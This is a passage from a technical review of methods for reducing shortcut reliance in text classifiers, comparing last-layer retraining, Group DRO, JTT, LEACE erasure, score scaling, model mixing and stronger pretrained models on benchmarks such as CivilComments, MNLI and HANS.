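Last-layer retraining assumes that the encoder has learnt the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence for this in bird pictures. A standard network scored 73.8% on its worst group, where the background was misleading, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the standard network had learnt to recognise the birds almost as well.

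The next table compares the three methods on text. All rows are for BERT.

| Study | Training | Group labels needed | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standard | None | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| | JTT | Validation data | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| | Group DRO | Training and validation data | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
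| Kirichenko and colleagues | Standard | None | 92.1% | 55.6% | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| | DFR | Validation data | 87.2% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 74.7% |

On CivilComments, all three methods raised worst-group accuracy to about 70%, but average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with JTT, 3.7 with Group DRO and 4.9 with DFR. On MNLI, JTT lost the most average accuracy and gained the least on the worst group.

Some of the gain on CivilComments may have little to do with identity words. Toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones, so a classifier with standard training tends to miss them. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, standard BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. Balancing the groups makes half the data toxic, which pushes the classifier to call more comments toxic. It then catches more of the toxic comments in this group but wrongly flags more harmless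 comments, which count most toward the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the two labels alone gives about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, likewise found that standard classifiers with rescaled scores for each label could match recent debiasing methods.

Worst-group figures are comparable only between studies that use the same groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which introduced SCER, uses four groups in one CivilComments experiment, defined by label and by whether a comment mentions any identity. Pooling the identities this way can hide the one with the lowest accuracy.

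### Finding the groups without identity labels

Ravuru and Srivastava replaced hand-labelled groups with short programs. They gave GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as an expression that is true or false for any text. One checks whether a comment contains a word from a list of religious terms. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each expression matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. On CivilComments, this process and removing duplicates reduced 1,695 proposals to 223.

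The next step tested whether each pattern predicts a label. To pass, a pattern had to be associated with a label in one part of the data, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 after correction for the number of tests, and again in a separate part. The ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision went on to the next stage.

The last stage tested whether BERT relied on each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether BERT predicted the pattern's associated label too often on texts that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. GPT-4o then edited texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and Qwen3-32B checked the edits. A pattern passed if removing it lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

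All ten CivilComments patterns passed. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by 52 points in one run, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. These figures overstate the effect of a single pattern, because the editor removed several patterns at once when they occurred together. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine passed and interjections failed.

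Each pattern divides the training data into four groups, by label and by whether the pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava sampled these groups equally, pooled the samples across the nine patterns and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The hand-labelled version of DFR gained slightly more on the worst group (14.5 points compared with 12.9) but lost three times as much average accuracy. The two methods also used different encoders and data selection, so the automatic groups may not explain the smaller loss.

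The patterns covered six of the eight identities and missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava needed identity labels only to measure the result. For comparison, they also formed groups from the ten single words most strongly tied to a label. All ten were insults and none was an identity word, but worst-group accuracy rose by almost six points to 64.8%, with large variation between runs. This is further evidence that part of DFR's benefit comes from rebalancing the labels.

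It is also doubtful that insults are a shortcut, since "idiot" may express toxicity just as "wonderful" expresses praise in a film review. Ravuru and Srivastava's test shows that BERT relies on insults, but not that it should stop relying on them. The causal test also made little difference to the result. DFR with all ten patterns reached 70.7%, and the 1.2-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

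### Erasing a feature direction

Instead of changing the weights on a representation, a developer can remove the shortcut from it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive a formula that makes a chosen feature invisible to every linear classifier while changing the representation as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the representation, rescaling it so that it varies equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ reverses this. In the rescaled space, $P$ picks out the part of the representation that correlates with the feature, and the formula subtracts that part. For a binary feature, this removes at most one direction. The developer needs to know which examples contain the feature but doesn't need their task labels.

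Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can detect a feature if and only if the average representation is the same with and without it. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But when they retrained the last layer on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 15.8 points.

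Averages that are equal over all biographies can still differ within a profession, and the retrained layer may have used those differences. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall condition from a stricter one that applies separately within each task label. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that erases the feature but preserves the representation's correlation with the task label.

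Preserving that correlation matters when the feature is associated with the label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI sample, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. The average representations of pairs with and without negation therefore differ partly because the pairs with negation include a higher share of contradictions. LEACE removes the whole difference, including the part that reflects the correct label. The marginal penalty described earlier has the same flaw.

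### Why the ranking reverses between tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava found that DFR was the best method for BERT on CivilComments but one of the worst on MNLI (table). SCER combines a worst-group loss with a penalty on the direction that represents the shortcut.

| Training | CivilComments, worst | Points lost on MNLI | MNLI, worst | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% | – | 62.1% | 52.4% |
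| DFR, last layer only | 71.8% | 3.4 | 37.9% | No gain |
| DFR, whole network | 67.0% | Under 1 | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 1.0 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 0.9 | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | About 15 | 35.2% | 57.3% |

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the frozen encoder. In toxicity detection, the shortcuts are mostly words associated with one label, and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments fairly well. The last layer can then reduce the weight on identity words while keeping it on signs of abuse. In MNLI, the shortcuts involve all three labels and often the relation between two sentences. If the encoder represents the hypotheses "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" almost identically, no choice of $V$ can give the two premise-hypothesis pairs different labels, and only a change to the encoder would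 help.

Retraining the whole network on the same kind of groups supports this explanation. On MNLI, it reached 68.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 37.9% for retraining only the last layer, a difference of about 27 of the group's 87 pairs. On CivilComments, where the encoder seems to contain what the last layer needs, retraining the whole network was less accurate on the worst group than retraining only the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers.

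But a frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also froze BERT's encoder on MNLI, and their worst-group accuracy rose by 8.8 points while average accuracy fell by only 0.7. In Korakakis and colleagues' experiments, DFR raised HANS accuracy by about ten points and lowered MNLI accuracy by half a point.

The way Ravuru and Srivastava built their groups may account for much of the difference. They took the groups from data BERT had already trained on, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data. Ravuru and Srivastava also balanced nine patterns at once rather than negation alone. One of these patterns, more than two shared words, occurs in 88.5% of entailments. Balancing it means half the entailments in that pattern's sample come from the other 11.5%, so the last layer learns from pairs that look quite unlike ordinary MNLI.

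The fitting procedure also affects accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the original version of DFR, whose penalty sets many weights to zero, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs. They switched to a more stable penalty for their main results. RoBERTa's results hardly varied even with the original penalty.

LEACE's 15-point loss on MNLI fits the earlier argument that erasing a cue also removes information about the label. Ravuru and Srivastava erased several patterns that together are associated with all three labels. They saw a similar loss on IMDb, where erasing sentiment-word patterns lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% in a single run, although BERT had barely relied on those words. They describe the erasure as an orthogonal projection, but the LEACE formula generally gives an oblique one, which preserves more of the representation. If their code used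 an orthogonal projection, some of the loss was avoidable.

### False alarms and missed toxic comments

An identity word that acts as a shortcut raises the toxicity score of every comment that contains it. Suppose the word doubles the odds of "toxic", and the classifier gives a harmless comment a 60% probability of being toxic and an abusive one 65%. Removing the word's influence lowers these probabilities to 43% and 48%. The classifier now correctly labels the harmless comment non-toxic but misses the abusive one.

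In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison of cue lists for product of experts, described earlier, their discovered patterns raised accuracy on harmless comments by 0.1 to 6.1 points, depending on the identity, compared with the average of three simpler lists. They lowered accuracy on toxic comments by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The gains were largest for comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many comments of each kind a moderator receives. Suppose accuracy for one identity rises by 6 points on harmless comments and falls by 6 points on toxic ones. With 900 harmless and 100 toxic comments, the classifier would raise 54 fewer false alarms and miss 6 more toxic comments. With 500 of each, it would raise 30 fewer false alarms and miss 30 more toxic comments. The decision also depends on how much harm each error does, and a missed threat may do more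 than a wrongly flagged comment.

Mean accuracy over the sixteen cells, weighted equally, was 77.6% with the discovered patterns, 78.0% to 78.2% with the simpler lists and 77.7% with standard training. Product of experts raised worst-group accuracy by seven points over standard training, but accuracy fell in other cells by about as much in total, so it became more even across the cells without rising overall.

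DFR may make the opposite trade-off. Toxic comments make up a far larger share of its balanced groups than of ordinary data, which makes the classifier more likely to flag comments. The 1.6-point drop in average accuracy is consistent with extra false alarms, since most comments in the test set are harmless. A developer choosing between DFR and product of experts for moderation would need both methods' accuracy in all sixteen cells, because the worst cell alone doesn't show which kind of error increased.

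## Choosing a balance point by tuning, score scaling and mixing

A published debiasing result is usually a single balance point, although the same method could reach others with different settings. Varying one setting traces a trade-off curve. The useful part of the curve is its Pareto frontier, where neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. Different published results from two methods may lie on the same curve, and a method with a better curve can look worse if its developers chose an unfavourable point on it.

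### Strength, upweighting and stopping time

Some settings act during training, such as the factor $\lambda$ by which JTT upweights the examples that its first classifier got wrong. In the log-odds model, suppose again that the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, and that the first classifier errs on exactly the 5% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. Counting those examples $\lambda$ times lowers the shortcut's weight from 2.94 to $2.94 - \log\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.1, the core feature outweighs the shortcut, and accuracy is 90% both in distribution and when the shortcut reverses. At $\lambda = 19$ the shortcut has no weight, and above 171 the classifier predicts the opposite of what the shortcut indicates.

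Almost any reasonable value of $\lambda$ works in this model, but on real data a larger $\lambda$ also gives more weight to errors unrelated to the shortcut. In Alavi's experiment, JTT lost 4.9 points on MNLI with $\lambda$ fixed at 6.

Developers can also adjust the strength of debiasing by changing the share of training examples they edit. On Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, standard training reached 99.2% accuracy in distribution and 0% in the worst group. Randomising the shortcuts in half of the images gave 85.7% and 40.3%, and randomising them in every image gave 73.0% and 70.9%. Mixing original text back into the training data similarly weakens the editing, although on SNLI it restored accuracy without lowering consistency.

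Either shorter or longer training can help. Group DRO needed early stopping on MNLI, whereas Alavi's rewrites needed longer training to help on HANS.

### Scaling the scores of each class

All of these settings require a new training run for each point. Robust scaling, which Seo and Han proposed in December 2024, moves the balance point after training. It multiplies the probability $p_c(x)$ of each class by a factor $s_c$ and predicts the class with the largest product:

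$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c\; s_c\, p_c(x)$$

The developer chooses the factors on validation data with group labels. Seo and Han try 401 values for each class, from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$, and set the factor for one class at a time. They keep the values that maximise a chosen measure, such as worst-group or average accuracy. The search takes a few seconds and leaves the network unchanged.

With two classes, scaling only moves the decision threshold. If the probability of "toxic", $p$, is multiplied by $s$ and the probability of "harmless" is left unchanged, the classifier predicts "toxic" when $p > 1/(1+s)$. The threshold is 50% for $s = 1$ and 33% for $s = 2$. Suppose a test set has 900 harmless and 100 toxic comments, and the unscaled classifier gets 873 and 55 of them right. Its average accuracy is 92.8%, and its worst-group accuracy, on the toxic comments, is 55%. If the lower threshold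 changes the counts to 837 and 70, average accuracy falls to 90.7% and worst-group accuracy rises to 70%.

The classifier still ranks the comments in the same order, so it relies on the shortcut as much as before. Suppose an identity word raises the toxicity score of a harmless comment from 30% to 40%. At the old threshold the comment passes with or without the word, but at the new one the classifier flags it only when the word is present.

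On CivilComments, scaling raised the worst-group accuracy of a standard DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 54.5% to 65.5%. Group DRO, which also needs group labels for the training data, reached 67.7% without scaling and 68.8% with it. The same table lists the scaled standard classifier's average accuracy as 92.5%, up slightly from 92.3%. Seo and Han chose the scaling factors separately for each measure, so the 65.5% and the 92.5% come from different balance points and don't show that scaling can raise worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy.

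They report joint results for CelebA, a set of photographs in which the task is to recognise hair colour and gender is the shortcut.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 34.5% |
| Standard, scaled for the worst group | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| Standard, scaled for the average | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Group DRO, unscaled | 93.2% | 88.4% |

The scaled classifier's best figures in the two columns are 95.8% and 82.1%, but no choice of factors in the table achieves both at once. Group DRO beats the classifier scaled for the worst group on both measures, so on this dataset using the group labels helped more than changing the threshold alone.

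A refinement sorts the validation examples into 20 clusters by their internal representation and chooses separate factors for each cluster. This raised worst-group accuracy to 67.0% on CivilComments, but it needs more labelled data. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, the clustered version reached only 60.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a single set of factors.

#### Robust coverage

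To compare whole curves, Seo and Han define robust coverage as the area under the frontier of robust accuracy against average accuracy. For worst-group accuracy it is

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_s \{\text{WGA}(s) : \text{Acc}(s) \ge c\}\; dc$$

where $\text{WGA}(s)$ and $\text{Acc}(s)$ are the worst-group and average accuracies with factors $s$. For each required level $c$ of average accuracy, the formula takes the best worst-group accuracy available at that level or above. On CivilComments, coverage was 57.2% for the standard classifier and 60.6% for Group DRO. The standard classifier's figure had a standard deviation of about five points between runs, so this difference could easily be chance.

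A more basic weakness of coverage is that it gives equal weight to every level of average accuracy from 0% to 100%. If the best worst-group accuracy occurs at an average accuracy of 92%, the frontier is flat at all lower levels, so that one point sets its height across 92% of the area's width. The steep part of the frontier, where the developer has to trade one accuracy for the other, hardly affects the result.

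### When the gain is a shifted threshold

On CelebA, giving the rarer hair colour more weight in training produced a trade-off that scaling the standard classifier's scores could also achieve. Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling doesn't produce a debiased representation, but they suggest that existing training methods may also work mainly by adjusting predictions. Where that is true, a developer can get the same result without retraining. The best threshold also depends on how common each label is, so it may change when the proportion of toxic comments changes.

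Results on FEVER provide evidence that a method can improve on a challenge set for shortcuts by correcting something else. In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) trained BERT with a version of Group DRO that used the labels as groups and had no information about shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 62.1% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and from 86.7% to 89.3% on FEVER itself. They attribute this to label proportions, since supported claims are twice as common as refuted ones in the training data but equally common in both test sets. This difference also means that FEVER's usual "in-distribution" test set isn't strictly in-distribution.

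The same method made little difference on HANS and PAWS, and a shifted threshold is unlikely to explain all the gains there. Product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS far more than randomly switching answers would have. However, this is a weak comparison, because scaling would switch the least confident answers first. For any method reported to improve accuracy on HANS, a better baseline would be a standard BERT scaled to match the debiased model's accuracy on the entailment half.

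### Setting the degree of concept removal

Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, make the degree of debiasing an explicit setting. Their shortcuts are topics such as food, which they call concepts. GPT-4o labels the topic of each review. A small network then turns the review's representation $x$ into a version $x_{\text{cont}}$ from which a topic classifier can no longer identify the topic, while a second network tries to rebuild $x$ so that other content survives. Finally, a third network $f$ maps both versions into a new space and minimises

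$$L_r = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \cos(f(x), f(x_{\text{cont}})) - M\big)$$

Setting $M = 0$ requires the representations of the two versions to point in the same direction, which removes topic information, while $M = 0.3$ requires a cosine similarity of only 0.7, so some topic information can remain. A developer who expects the topic to stay useful can use the opposite loss, $\max(0, \cos(f(x), f(x_{\text{cont}})) - M)$, which pushes the representations apart and strengthens the topic shortcut.

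With RoBERTa on IMDb, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.7% in distribution and from 78.8% to 83.5% on reviews whose topics were balanced across the labels. On Yelp reviews, it rose from 93.8% to 94.8% and from 89.3% to 91.5%, respectively. The two gains on each dataset may come from different classifiers, much like the separately optimised figures for robust scaling. When Kocak and colleagues varied $M$, they tested removal only on the balanced reviews and strengthening only on the ordinary ones. If their main results follow the same division, they don't show that a single classifier can avoid the trade-off.

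The experiment also doesn't show that $M$ moves a classifier along a trade-off curve. As $M$ rose, accuracy fell unevenly on both kinds of test, but each kind used a different loss function. To choose a value of $M$, a developer would need both accuracies for the same classifier at each value.

### Interpolating between two classifiers

A developer who has both a standard and a debiased classifier can mix them. Weight interpolation averages their parameters, computing $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{deb}}$. Output interpolation averages their scores or probabilities and requires running both networks.

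For linear classifiers, averaging the weights and averaging the scores give the same result. In the example with a core weight of 2.20 and a shortcut weight of 2.94, if the debiased classifier uses only the core, the mixture keeps the full core weight and gives the shortcut a weight of $(1-\alpha) \times 2.94$. Once $\alpha$ passes about 25%, the core outweighs the shortcut. In-distribution accuracy then drops from 95% to 90%, and accuracy when the shortcut reverses jumps from 5% to 90%. The strength of the evidence varies across real texts, so accuracy should change more gradually.

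*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the weights of a pretrained image model and those of its fine-tuned version. An equal mixture generally improved accuracy under shift with little or no loss on the original task. The paper covers only image classification and leaves open how to find the best mixing coefficient $\alpha$ for a particular shift. Text classifiers may be harder to mix this way. The 100 BERT runs on MNLI described earlier ended in separate loss basins, and a model halfway between two basins can perform worse than the model in either one. Starting the debiasing run from the standard classifier's weights might avoid this.

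Output interpolation has direct evidence from text. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, first divide each network's scores $z$ by a temperature $T$, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on in-distribution validation data. Without this step, an overconfident network can dominate the mixture. They then average the probabilities:

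$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{std}}/T_{\text{std}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{deb}}/T_{\text{deb}})$$

The mixture of standard and robust models scored higher on average than either kind alone across eleven natural shifts in photographs and satellite data. It scored 90.3% in distribution, compared with 88.7% for the standard models and 86.8% for the robust ones. Under shift it scored 74.5%, compared with 65.2% for the standard models and 72.3% for the robust ones.

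Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the two classifiers rely on independent features. If the standard classifier's features are missing from the new data, its output becomes uncertain and the robust classifier determines the mixture's prediction. If the relationship between those features and the labels reverses, the standard classifier is confidently wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that the mixture's accuracy then lies between the accuracies of the two classifiers.

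They tested the second case on MNLI, CivilComments and bird pictures, with Group DRO as the robust method. Average accuracy on MNLI was 82.9% with standard training, 81.5% with Group DRO and 82.8% with the mixture. On CivilComments it was 92.8%, 86.3% and 91.4%, respectively. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the three datasets, was about 61% for standard training and 83% for Group DRO. The published overall averages imply about 75% for the mixture. The mixture therefore kept roughly two thirds of Group DRO's worst-group gain and avoided most of its loss in average accuracy on the two text datasets.

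### Choosing settings without shifted data

In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to the right setting because it tends to favour the classifier that still uses the shortcut. When Kumar and colleagues chose the mixing weights by in-distribution accuracy instead of calibrating and averaging equally, accuracy under shift fell from 74.7% to 72.1% over all fourteen datasets, while in-distribution accuracy stayed about the same.

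Tuning on shifted data works better but uses knowledge of the shift. Utama and colleagues point out that most challenge sets lack a development set. Honda and colleagues add that a separate development set doesn't solve the problem if it has the same distribution as the test set. A developer who tunes on half of HANS and tests on the other half learns how well the method can handle HANS, but not how well it would handle an unforeseen shift. This objection is weaker when the shortcut is known. Someone who expects word overlap to be misleading can reasonably collect pairs where it is and tune on those.

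To see how methods perform without such knowledge, Honda and colleagues reran several with public code and used only in-distribution data for selection. The last three rows show results for their own method, which combines several small classifiers.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | Symmetric, v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% | 86.7% | 58.5% |
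| Confidence regularisation, unknown shortcut | 84.5% | 63.7% | 90.5% | 31.0% | 87.1% | 59.7% |
| JTT | 80.7% | 57.3% | 89.4% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 53.0% |
| Experts, learned weights | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% | 87.0% | 58.9% |
| Experts, equal weights | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% | 87.6% | 62.2% |
| Experts, pessimistic rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 85.3% | 61.8% |

Confidence regularisation still helped on HANS, but on PAWS it scored below standard training, whereas the annealed version had earlier scored 43.0%. Honda and colleagues say the original annealing setting had been tuned on the challenge sets, although the 2020 follow-up describes choosing its settings from training data. JTT's HANS score agrees with the lower of its earlier results. Different selection rules could explain some of the disagreement between studies, which also differ in other ways. A clean test would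 run the same code twice, changing only the data used for selection.

#### Mixing experts after training

Honda and colleagues' method postpones the choice until after training. It replaces BERT's output layer with 10 or 15 small classifiers, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for each text. A penalty encourages the router to send different texts to different experts, in the hope that the experts will rely on different features. At test time the developer can keep the router's weights, weight the experts equally or use a pessimistic rule:

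$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y\; \min_k\; p^k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p^k(y \mid x)$ is expert $k$'s probability for label $y$. Suppose one expert gives 85% to entailment, 12% to neutral and 3% to contradiction, and another gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. Equal weighting picks entailment, which has the highest average, 47.5%. The pessimistic rule picks neutral, because neutral's lowest probability is 12%, compared with 10% for entailment and 3% for contradiction.

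On MNLI and QQP, applying the three rules to the same trained network gives three different balance points. The pessimistic rule improves accuracy under shift the most but also reduces in-distribution accuracy the most, and its QQP accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs. On FEVER, equal weighting improved accuracy both in distribution and under shift. Training requires no shifted data, but the developer still has to pick a rule, and the best one depends on the shift.

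The router's penalty may help with that choice. It measures how similarly the router treats different texts, and computing it requires no labels. It averaged 0.02 on MNLI and 0.63 on HANS, and 0.003 on QQP and 0.33 on PAWS. Honda and colleagues suggest switching to a cautious rule when the penalty changes sharply. This could work if shifted texts arrive together, but the penalty compares the texts in a batch, so a few shifted texts among many ordinary ones might barely change it. Part of the increase on HANS may also reflect how alike its template sentences are. On FEVER the penalty fell under shift, and Honda and colleagues don't know how large a change should count as a threat.

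### When debiasing pays

A developer who must use a single classifier needs to weigh the gain against the cost. Suppose a share $q$ of future inputs is shifted, and debiasing raises accuracy on those inputs by $G$ points and lowers it on the rest by $C$ points. Overall accuracy rises when

$$qG > (1-q)\,C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

In Alavi's experiment, product of experts with overlap features lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points and raised HANS accuracy by 10.8. At these rates, overall accuracy would stay the same if about 11% of inputs were like HANS, since $1.3/(1.3 + 10.8) \approx 0.11$. It would rise by 1.1 points if 20% of inputs were like HANS and fall by 0.7 if 5% were.

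The same calculation works for each step along a curve, using the additional loss and gain in accuracy from that step. For Honda and colleagues' experts, moving from learned to equal weights loses 1.4 points on MNLI and gains 4.2 on HANS, so it raises overall accuracy if more than 25% of inputs are shifted. Moving from equal weights to the pessimistic rule loses another 2.0 points and gains 3.6, so that step helps only if more than 36% are shifted. A developer who expects 30% should therefore stop at equal weights.

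These thresholds are approximate. With three runs per method, allowing two standard errors either way for both the loss in in-distribution accuracy and the gain on HANS puts the 11% threshold anywhere from about 7% to 17%. More importantly, the calculation assumes that shifted inputs resemble HANS, where half the pairs are true entailments. Product of experts gained 38.5 points on the non-entailment half and lost 16.9 on the entailment half. If every shifted pair were a non-entailment, the break-even share would be 3%. If more than about 70% were true entailments, debiasing would lower accuracy on the shifted pairs too, and no value of $q$ would justify it.

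The rule also treats every error as equally harmful. If an error on a shifted input did twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share would fall from 11% to about 6%. A platform that has promised a minimum standard for every group may have to debias even when overall accuracy falls. If there are several kinds of shift, the rule needs a share and a gain for each. Some gains may be negative, because removing one shortcut can expose another.

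Finally, developers rarely know $q$ before deployment. After deployment, they can estimate it by labeling a random sample of real inputs, but they can also use that sample to compare the two classifiers directly, without the rule.

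## Stronger pretrained models and prompted language models

Besides changing how they train a given pretrained model or use its outputs, developers can start from a better model. In the log-odds example with a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, suppose better pretraining raises the core feature's accuracy from 90% to 96%. The core feature's weight rises from 2.20 to 3.18, above the shortcut's 2.94. The classifier then follows the core feature whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy is 96% whether the shortcut is present, absent or reversed. But better pretraining only helps with shortcuts that compete with a feature it improves.

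### Standard training on newer models

RoBERTa-base is about as large as BERT-base but was pretrained on much more text. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, it scored 74.5% on HANS after standard training on MNLI, compared with 52.4% for BERT. No debiasing method in their study brought BERT above 65.0%. Product of experts raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points, and the version that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue raised it by 4.1.

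Debiasing seems to have reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI only slightly. The model scored 87.3% with product of experts and 87.4% with one version of last-layer retraining, a method whose results on this model stayed close to those of standard training.

JTT raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that giving more weight to the first classifier's errors amplifies them. The results on the two halves of HANS suggest a simpler explanation, that JTT reduced accuracy on the entailment half, from 98.5% to 94.3%, without improving it on the non-entailment half, where it stayed at about 50.5%.

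Alavi repeated the edit-based methods on DeBERTa-v3-base, a later relative of BERT, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with an added classification layer. The last row is for a larger Qwen model that received only a prompt.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | HANS | HANS non-entailment | Worst HANS cell | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Standard | 90.2% | 77.3% | 54.8% | 30.1% | 5.5% |
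| | PEEL | 90.3% | 78.6% | 57.3% | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| | All twelve kinds of rewrite | 90.2% | 79.3% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 3.9% |
| | Edits that change predictions most | 90.2% | 79.7% | 59.7% | 33.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Standard | 87.7% | 67.7% | 36.4% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| | PEEL | 87.3% | 69.5% | 39.7% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| | All twelve kinds of rewrite | 87.1% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| | Edits that change predictions most | 87.5% | 69.3% | 40.2% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
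| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None, prompt only | 73.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% | 69.6% | – |

Debiasing raised DeBERTa's accuracy on HANS by 1.3 to 2.4 points without lowering its accuracy on MNLI. It raised the small Qwen model's HANS accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Qwen's HANS gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but all three methods more than doubled its accuracy in its worst cell.

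These small gains may be due more to the methods than to the models. Alavi ran only edit-based methods on these models, and on BERT those methods had also gained much less than product of experts with overlap features.

Standard DeBERTa had much higher overall accuracy on both MNLI and HANS than BERT debiased with product of experts and overlap features. The debiased BERT was still more accurate on the non-entailment half of HANS (58.5%) and in the worst cell (38.7%). A developer who cares mostly about pairs where overlap is misleading would therefore gain little from switching to DeBERTa alone.

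The same pattern is clearer in Alavi's bird pictures because the edits there cover every known shortcut. Across six pretrained image models of increasing size, standard training gave worst-group accuracies of 54.7% to 85.4%. PEEL raised all six to 97.1% to 99.4%. Its advantage shrank from 42.5 points to 13.9, but the best pretrained model still relied on the shortcuts after standard training.

### Gains that depend on the shortcut

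RoBERTa's lead over BERT on HANS is uneven. Both columns are for standard training, and the rows are the three non-entailment cells.

| Non-entailment cell | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap in general | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa usually classifies pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" correctly. But when the hypothesis is a contiguous part of the premise and the premise does not entail it, RoBERTa still predicts "entailment" about 70% of the time.

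Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar pattern by editing examples. Of the ten cues they found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, including all three that measure word overlap. The three cues that affected only BERT combine negation or absolute words such as "never" with other words. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to these three, but that is too strong for two of them, which were tested on 47 and 75 edited pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

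On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models, better pretraining helped even less. With product of experts, RoBERTa scored 31.8% on the first of ANLI's three parts, and BERT scored 22.9%. On the other two parts, RoBERTa scored 27.4% and 29.8%, slightly below BERT and below the 33% expected from guessing. The writers of those two parts were trying to fool RoBERTa models, so these parts are harder for RoBERTa by design.

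The order reversed in toxicity detection, where RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments after standard training was 55.7%, 3.3 points below BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining goes with "deeper demographic shortcut absorption".

Their own edits don't support this explanation. Removing any of the six patterns that contain identity words lowered the probability of "toxic" slightly less for RoBERTa than for BERT. For sexual orientation terms, for example, it fell by 47.6 points for RoBERTa and 49.4 for BERT.

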